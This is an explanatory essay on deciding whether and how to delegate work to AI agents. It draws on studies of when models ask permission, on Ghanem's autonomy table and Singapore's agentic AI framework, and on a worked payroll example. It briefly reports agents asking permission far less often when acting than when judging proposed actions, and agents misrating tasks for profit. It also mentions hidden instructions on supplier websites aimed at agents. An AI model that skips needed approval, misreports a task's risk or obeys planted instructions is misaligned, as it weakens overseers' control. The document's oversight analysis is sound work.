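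Models, like people, don't always act in line with their stated judgements. Every model asked for permission less often when it carried out some of the same tasks with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose judgements agreed best with those of three human annotators, asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask in 4.2% of its attempts. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But a delegator who tests an agent only by describing actions and asking whether it should go ahead may overestimate how often it will stop to ask.

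*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how sure a model has to be before it acts without a person. Eight models made predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, after learning how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. Each model then either acted on its prediction or passed the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini passed about half of its decisions to a person when the stated accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%.

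Under Chow's rule, a model that acts only when its chance of being right is above p behaves as if an error is 1/(1 − p) times as bad as asking a person. On this reading, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error was about twice as bad as asking, and GPT-5-nano as if it was 11 times as bad. Nobody had told either model anything about how bad errors or asking were. A delegator who swapped one model for the other would have unintentionally changed the level of oversight.

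Telling a model how much worse an error is than asking helps it decide, especially if it also reasons first. When an error was four times as bad as asking, GPT-5-mini made the better choice 65% of the time without this information, 76% with it, and 87% with more reasoning as well. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B barely improved from the information alone (from 62% to 64%), but reached 79% when it also reasoned.

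Explicit rules worked even better in Pochampally's tests, where three models given a written policy on when to ask followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. A delegator should therefore state which actions need permission instead of expecting the agent to infer it. However, the test cases were short, and a written rule did not protect PocketOS's database.

### Does matching work to the delegatee help?

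Few experiments test whether delegators would get better results by using the recommended properties to decide whether and how to delegate. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested one part of the advice, matching the work to the delegatee. An AI model classified distorted pictures of things such as bears and boats, and delegated those it estimated a person was more likely to classify correctly than it was.

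In an experiment with 196 participants, this division of labour produced more correct answers than either people or the AI achieved alone. People who received the delegated pictures were also more accurate and more satisfied than people who received random ones, whether or not they knew an AI had selected them. The AI had picked out pictures that suited people, so their higher accuracy doesn't show that delegation made them more skilled. The experiment supports choosing a delegatee by its ability at the particular case, but only for tasks without serious or irreversible consequences, such as classifying a picture of a boat.

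### What the list leaves out

Enjoyment, which Tomašev and colleagues leave out of their list, seems to matter to delegators. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and tasks where they feared losing their job (−0.22). In arts, design and media, the average desire for automation was above the midpoint for only 17.1% of tasks. Lubars and Tan's respondents wanted less AI involvement in reading bedtime stories to their child (1.8) than in scheduling an important business meeting (3.0), although they considered the meeting riskier. Across their whole survey, however, the correlation between enjoyment and desired AI involvement was weak (−0.10) and not significant after correction.

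Enjoying a task lowers D, the delegator's cost of doing it, in the rule for when to delegate. Suppose writing a family newsletter takes an hour that its author values at €20, but she gets €30 worth of pleasure from it. Her D is −€10, so even a free and flawless agent is not worth using.

Learning is a reason to keep some tasks even when they are not enjoyable. Lubars and Tan asked people whether they wanted to master a task and not just complete it, and found no significant link between this and their willingness to delegate. People may be giving learning too little weight, since practice helps them check an agent's work later, and skills can fade without it. Suppose a trainee accountant could save 30 hours, worth €900, by giving her first 20 tax returns to an agent. If doing them herself would teach her to catch errors that would otherwise cost €2,000 over the next year, she should keep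 them. A colleague who has already done hundreds of returns would learn nothing from these and should delegate them.

Few studies seem to have examined whether delegators consider fairness to the person who receives the work. Participants in Hemmer and colleagues' study were more satisfied, but the AI passed them pictures that suited them. An agent that passes on only the tasks it finds difficult could make people less satisfied. Suppose five clerks share 250 customer calls a day, 25 of them abusive, so each clerk gets five abusive calls out of 50. If an agent takes the 200 easiest calls and one clerk handles the rest, half of that clerk's calls are abusive. A delegator who looks only at the properties of each call will not notice this problem, because each transfer may be sensible by itself.

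Finally, people may consider who will be blamed. Lubars and Tan cite earlier research suggesting that people may delegate partly to share responsibility. In their own survey, however, the need to hold someone accountable had no significant link with willingness to delegate. Suppose a purchasing clerk makes a mistake in 5% of orders and an agent in 8%. Each mistake costs the company €1,000, and the clerk loses €300 of her bonus for each mistake her manager blames on her. If the manager blames her for all of her own mistakes but only a third of the agent's, an order costs her €15 on average if she does it herself and €8 if she delegates it. She will therefore delegate, which costs the company an extra €30 per order on average.

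Blame can also discourage useful delegation. If the agent made mistakes in only 3% of orders, but the clerk lost €600 for each mistake because she had "let a machine do it", delegating would cost her an average of €18 per order and she would keep the work. If she were blamed equally for her own mistakes and the agent's, she would have a reason to give the work to whichever of them made fewer.

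## How should the properties be combined when they conflict?

A task's properties can support different decisions about whether and how to delegate it. Suppose a company with 150 employees wants to replace its payroll supplier. Each month it pays €400,000 into the supplier's account, and the supplier pays the staff. An agent could help with five parts of the change: gathering public price quotes, reconciling the pay records, choosing the new supplier, writing to staff, and switching the bank details. Switching the bank details is quick, cheap and simple because it only involves copying one account number, but it is also the part that could send a month's wages to a stranger.

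The table gives each part an illustrative rating from 1 to 5, where a higher number is a reason for more caution. The agent reconciles the records on a copy that nobody is using yet.

| Property | Quotes | Records | Choice | Letter | Bank details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Duration | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Criticality | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
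| Uncertainty | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Difficulty of checking | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of undoing | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Contextuality | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Subjectivity | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.33** | **3.00** | **3.33** | **2.44** | **2.11** |

### What a weighted score hides

A weighted score is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by the importance of its property. With equal weights, it amounts to the average in the last row. Suppose the company lets an agent act within set limits if the average is below 2.25, requires approval for each action up to 3.25, and leaves anything higher to a person. The agent can then switch the bank details without asking but needs approval to correct a record on an unused copy.

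The score goes wrong because good ratings offset bad ones. A low fee lowers the average as much as an undo function would, but it can't recover a lost €400,000. Complexity, duration and cost also tend to rise and fall together, so the score counts a task's small size three times.

If criticality and reversibility count more than 2.6 times as much as the other properties, the bank switch scores higher than both the records and the letter. But a company that adjusts the weights to get this result must already know that the bank switch is risky, and the same weights may fail on the next task.

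Ratings also compress large differences. A mistake that costs €400,000 is 10,000 times as expensive as one that costs €40, but a rating of 5 is only five times a rating of 1. Multiplying the likelihood of a mistake by its severity, as in a common kind of risk matrix, doesn't solve this if both are ratings. If the uncertainty rating is used as the likelihood, the bank switch gets 1 × 5 = 5 and the letter scores higher, with 2 × 3 = 6.

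The expected-loss rule avoids this problem because it uses real probabilities and costs. If there is a 0.5% chance of paying the wrong account and nobody can recover the money, the expected loss is €2,000, which easily justifies a phone call. The company should use that calculation wherever it can estimate the numbers. A score based on ratings is better for small decisions, such as which of many low-stakes tasks to audit first.

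### Letting one bad property set a limit

Under a cap, one bad property restricts the agent however good the others are. Suppose a rating of 5 on any property means that the agent needs approval for each action. This rule applies to the bank switch, but also to the records, the choice of supplier and the letter, so four parts with quite different problems get the same treatment. The records are rated 5 for contextuality because they contain 150 people's salaries. To keep those salaries private, the company needs a trustworthy agent with narrow access, and approving every correction does not help with that.

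Caps also become stricter as the list of properties grows. If each task has an independent 10% chance of a bad rating on each of nine properties, 61% of tasks will need approval, which may overwhelm the reviewers. But a task rated 4 on all nine properties would not trigger the cap.

A cap is more precise if it depends on a combination of properties. If the company required approval only for parts rated at least 4 for both criticality and difficulty of undoing, only the bank switch would need it. A typo in a newsletter would no longer trigger a review just because the newsletter can't be recalled. The letter to staff would also go out without approval, although giving the wrong payday could cause real trouble.

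### Discarding options that another option beats

A third method compares ways of doing a task instead of adding up the task's properties. The company might have four ways to switch the bank details:

| Method | Cost | Chance of a wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | €1 | 0.5% |
| Agent, after someone phones the supplier | €15 | 0.05% |
| Accountant alone | €20 | 0.3% |
| Accountant, after a phone call, with a second person's approval | €40 | 0.02% |

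The company can discard the accountant working alone, because the agent with a phone call is both cheaper and safer. The other three methods remain. The agent working alone remains only because it is the cheapest, and this kind of comparison never eliminates an option that is best on one measure, however bad it is on the others.

This method also discards fewer options as the number of criteria grows. If ten options have random, unrelated ratings, on average about three survive with two criteria and almost all ten survive with nine.

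The company therefore needs a way to choose among the remaining methods. Tomašev and colleagues describe a delegator that maximises the chance of success within strict limits on how much private information it reveals and how much it spends on checking. For the bank switch, the company could first exclude any method with more than a 0.1% chance of a wrong account, which rules out the agent acting alone. It could then choose the method with the lowest expected cost, which is the accountant with a second approver at €120, compared with €215 for the agent with a phone call.

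### Ghanem's five criteria

Ghanem turns a set of caps into a table that gives the highest level of autonomy for an action. The table is for software security and uses five criteria:

- Consequence is Ghanem's word for criticality.
- Reversibility is, in Ghanem's view, the most important of the five.
- Time-criticality is high if the action can't wait for as long as a competent person would need to review it.
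- Verifiability is high if an independent check exists, which for an AI reviewer means a ρ close to 1.
- Adversarial exposure is high if an attacker can influence what the agent sees, or if the action affects training data, models or the checks themselves.

| Highest level | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4: the agent acts, and people find out afterwards or not at all | Reversible, low consequence, checkable and unexposed | Removing duplicate security alerts |
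| 3: the agent acts within limits, and a person can stop it and audits a sample | Reversible or checkable, with no time for review; or all but one of the conditions for level 4 | Blocking a suspicious internet address for a limited time |
| 2: the agent acts once a person approves | High consequence or hard to reverse, with time for review | Merging AI-written code that handles logins |
| 1: the agent advises, and a person decides and acts | Hard to check, and either high consequence or exposed | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system that an attacker may have manipulated |
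| Always a person | Changing the specification or the agent's limits, accepting the remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a safeguard, or signing off an incident | |

At level 0, a person does the work and the machine at most supplies information. The levels apply to single actions, not whole jobs. For example, an agent that tests a company's security may act at level 3 when it attacks an isolated copy of a system, but it needs approval for each live target.

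The conditions overlap. If every criterion is either high or low, there are 32 combinations. Twenty meet the conditions for exactly one level, eleven meet the conditions for two, and one meets none. The combination that meets none describes an urgent but trivial action that nobody can undo or check and no attacker can influence, such as a friendly closing remark in a live chat.

Reconciling the pay records is one of the ambiguous cases. A mistake could affect 150 people's pay, so the consequence is high. But the agent works on a copy, the totals have to match, no outsider can influence the records, and there is plenty of time for review. The task meets all but one of the conditions for level 4, which allows level 3, but the high consequence and time for review point to level 2. A reviewer could have to approve hundreds of corrections at level 2, but only audit a few at level 3.

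When a task meets the conditions for two levels in the table, a workable compromise is to take the lower level if there is time for review, and the higher one if there isn't and the action is reversible. Because the table gives the highest permissible level, one could argue for always taking the higher of the two. That would let the agent in the control-system example act with approval whenever there was time for review, since a high-consequence action also meets the conditions for level 2, but Ghanem allows it only to advise. Always taking the lower level would fail when, for example, a server may be leaking data and nobody can tell quickly whether it is. Disconnecting the server is urgent, reversible and hard to check, so the agent would be limited to giving advice that nobody has time to read.

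The company can also avoid the ambiguity by changing the task so that the agent works on a copy of the payroll file. Mistakes in the copy hurt nobody until it is loaded into the live payroll system, so the agent can work freely. Loading it has serious consequences if the file is wrong, so a person should approve that one action.

The table is too permissive about some urgent actions. Switching the bank details normally needs approval, because the consequence is high, the payment is hard to reverse and there is time for review. But suppose an email says the old account will close at midnight. If the bank automatically checks that the name matches the account number, the switch becomes urgent and checkable, which is enough for level 3. The agent could then go ahead without asking, and a fraudster could cause this just by inventing a deadline.

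Ghanem's text does not support that result. Ghanem writes that an agent may act quickly only if the action can be reversed within a time the organisation can tolerate, and that other actions must wait for approval or be unavailable to the agent. The table should also require reversibility for urgent actions at level 3.

Finally, each organisation has to decide what counts as high or low. The letter to staff, with a criticality of 3, could count as either. Ghanem accepts that letting organisations set these thresholds makes the framework easier to adopt but makes organisations harder to compare.

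### What Singapore's framework counts

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance for companies of all kinds. The framework treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, much as EU law does, and lists factors that affect each. Impact depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, what it can do there, and whether its changes are easy to reverse. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the task's complexity and, again, access to outside systems.

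In the May version, IMDA added two factors that affect likelihood: the complexity of the whole system of agents and whether an outside company provides or operates the agent. The framework gives no weights or formula for combining the factors.

Ghanem's table gives a level of autonomy as its result, while IMDA treats autonomy as one cause of risk. A company using IMDA's factors therefore has to assume a level of autonomy, assess the risk, and reduce the autonomy if the risk is too high.

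| Property | Tomašev and colleagues | Ghanem | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Yes | Yes | Yes, as tolerance of error |
| Reversibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verifiability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complexity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exposure to attack | No | Yes | Yes, through outside systems |
| Time available for review | No | Yes | No |
| Contextuality | Yes | No | Only the sensitivity of the data |
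| Subjectivity | Yes | No | No |
| Cost and duration | Yes | No | No |

Only criticality and reversibility appear on all three lists. Leaving out cost and duration is reasonable, because both matter more to whether a task is worth delegating than to how much freedom an agent should have. Exposure to attack is a useful addition, because fraud may be the biggest risk in switching the bank details, and none of the nine ratings at the start of the payroll example covers it.

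Leaving out subjectivity is harder to justify in a general framework. Ghanem has some reason to do so, because the table always requires a person to decide what the software is for. IMDA suggests letting users set their own approval limits, for example for purchases above a certain amount, which allows for different attitudes to risk. Neither scheme would show the company that its choice of payroll supplier depends partly on what its staff want, such as a good phone app or someone to call about a wrong payslip.

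The two schemes only partly cover contextuality. IMDA considers the harm an agent could do by leaking data, but not the chance that the agent lacks the background to do the job. For example, an employee might work four days a week under an unwritten agreement. An agent reconciling the records might mistake her hours for an error and change them, and neither scheme has a criterion that directly covers this risk.

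### Dividing up the payroll job

The methods agree on parts of the payroll job and disagree about others.

| Part | Average | Cap on any rating of 5 | Ghanem's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | Within limits | Within limits | Level 3 |
| Records | Approval | Approval | Level 2 or 3 |
| Choice | A person decides | Approval | Level 1 or 2 |
| Letter | Approval | Approval | Level 2, or 3 if the consequence counts as low |
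| Bank details | Within limits | Approval | Level 2 |

They differ most seriously on the bank details, where the average is clearly wrong. For the choice of supplier, the cap is too lenient because it lets an agent pick the supplier as long as someone approves, and a manager who sees a finished recommendation may simply accept it. IMDA also warns that agents may be biased when selecting suppliers. Quotes are not quite safe enough for level 4, because a supplier's website could contain hidden instructions for the agent.

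A sensible division of the work would combine these results with what each property says about the delegatee:

| Part | Delegatee | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes | A cheap agent with no access to company data | Someone opens the links for the best three offers |
| Records | A trusted agent that can read the pay records but change only a copy | An accountant checks the totals and mismatches, then approves the finished file |
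| Choice | The finance manager, using an agent's comparison | The manager asks staff what they need and writes down the criteria before seeing the comparison |
| Letter | An agent drafts it without seeing anyone's pay | The personnel manager edits and sends it |
| Bank details | An accountant | The accountant phones the number in the signed contract, and a second person approves |

Two parts of a task can both need approval and still need different delegatees. The company should give the records to an agent it trusts with salaries, but almost any agent can draft the letter.

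### Who rates the task, and what if they are wrong?

Every method depends on the ratings, and the person who knows a task best may also want a particular outcome. Suppose the personnel manager wants her letter to go out today, so she rates the difficulty of undoing it at 4 instead of 5. The average falls only from 2.44 to 2.33, and the letter still needs approval, but under the cap this one change removes the need for approval. A cap protects better against a single serious problem, but it also gives a rater more reason to lower a single rating.

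Ghanem separates three roles that could help with this. An operator approves or performs individual actions, and a supervisor adjusts the agent's limits within company policy. An accountable owner sets the policy, decides which actions may reach levels 3 and 4, and answers for the results. The owner must be independent of the team that builds or operates the models. That independence may be impossible in a company of five people, so an outside accountant could review the ratings once a year.

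AI raters can have similar problems. In the markets that Tomašev and colleagues imagine, agents bid for work, so an agent's operator would profit from having it describe a difficult task as easy. Even an agent with nothing to gain may miss a danger when it rates a task and miss it again when it does the task.

Honest people also make mistakes. One remedy is to have two people rate each task and use the stricter rating, but this produces more false alarms. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 5 on each property. If all nine properties can trigger the cap, one rater wrongly restricts 37% of harmless tasks and two raters restrict 60%. If only criticality and reversibility can trigger it, the figures are 10% and 19%. A company that uses the stricter rating should therefore let only a few properties trigger the cap.

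It also helps to ask for facts instead of opinions. Asking people to rate reversibility from 1 to 5 invites guesswork, but others can check the answer to "Who could undo this, how long would it take, and when did someone last try?" Ghanem's worked examples do this. For example, an agent may disconnect a live server at level 3 only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise, the agent needs approval.

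Facts can still mislead if they are about the wrong question. The May version of IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a business-software company, used an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as correcting links between systems, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed repair. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

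Dayos considers everything in the first tier fully reversible, which seems doubtful for access requests. The company can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but the person may have had two weeks to read confidential files, or longer if the audit sample missed the request. A thief could also pretend to be an employee, ask for a password reset, and then confirm the result. None of the three questions covers exposure to attack. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rate for the agent.

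Comparing how often the agent was wrong before anyone corrected it, using a random sample from each tier, can show whether the ratings were right. Incident rates are a less reliable test because they also depend on how many mistakes engineers catch. If low-risk requests cause three incidents per 1,000 and high-risk requests cause one, the ratings might be wrong, or engineers might be catching most of the high-risk mistakes.

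### When the ratings change halfway

An action's rating may apply only for a limited time. Suppose an agent enters the new supplier's bank details on the 3rd of the month and the wages go out on the 25th. Until then, anyone can correct the account number in a minute. The company could let the agent enter the details at once, as long as a person confirms them by the 24th and before any other payment to the supplier.

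A task can also become riskier without warning. An agent that gathers public quotes may find that one supplier gives prices only to companies that upload a list of their employees and salaries. The contextuality of this part has risen from 1 to 5, so a cheap agent should not continue. If the company has kept salary data away from this agent, the agent can't upload the list.

The company could let an agent raise the rating of its own task but not lower it. If the agent raises a rating unnecessarily, someone loses a few minutes answering a question, but if it lowers one wrongly, nobody may notice until the money is gone. This fits Ghanem's rule that only people may change an agent's limits.

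Tomašev and colleagues recommend generating several plans at the start, with estimates of success, cost and duration for each, and keeping the alternatives to make it easier to change course. If the chosen payroll supplier withdraws, a company that kept its second choice can switch to it. The company should still check the old estimates, because the second supplier may have raised its prices.

### Safe parts, risky whole

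Parts of a task that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. Suppose a fraudster posing as the new supplier emails the company and asks an agent to update the phone number in its contact list. This is a simple, reversible change that hardly anyone would want to be asked to approve. Later, the fraudster sends new bank details. The accountant phones the supplier at the number in the contact list, and the fraudster confirms the account. Both steps followed the rules, but changing the phone number made the call useless as a check on the bank details. This is why the accountant should use the number in the signed contract.

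Honest mistakes can also spread from one part to another. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that leads to orders for far too much or too little. Suppose the agent gathering quotes writes down 105 employees instead of 150. One supplier charges €200 a month plus €6 per employee, and another charges €540 plus €3. The first is cheaper for 105 employees (€830 compared with €855), but the second is cheaper for 150 (€990 compared with €1,100). The quotes had a criticality of only 1, but the mistake would cost the company €110 a month. A part should therefore be rated at least as critical as the decisions that depend on it, unless someone checks its result first.

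Small risks also add up across the parts of a job, as they do across the steps of a long task. Splitting a task until every part has a precise check can hide the total risk, because each part looks acceptable to the person who rates it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose writing permission rules as code, so that an organisation can check before deployment whether many individual permissions are safe in combination. For example, a program could confirm that no agent can change both a supplier's phone number and its account number. Such a check would catch only combinations that somebody had thought to forbid, and the fraudster in the example could still use two different agents.

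The company should therefore rate the whole job before its parts, by asking what someone who controlled every agent involved could do. In the payroll example, that person could redirect €400,000 a month until an unpaid employee complained. This is a good reason to leave final approval of the bank details to a person whom none of the agents can replace, even if every agent has an excellent record.
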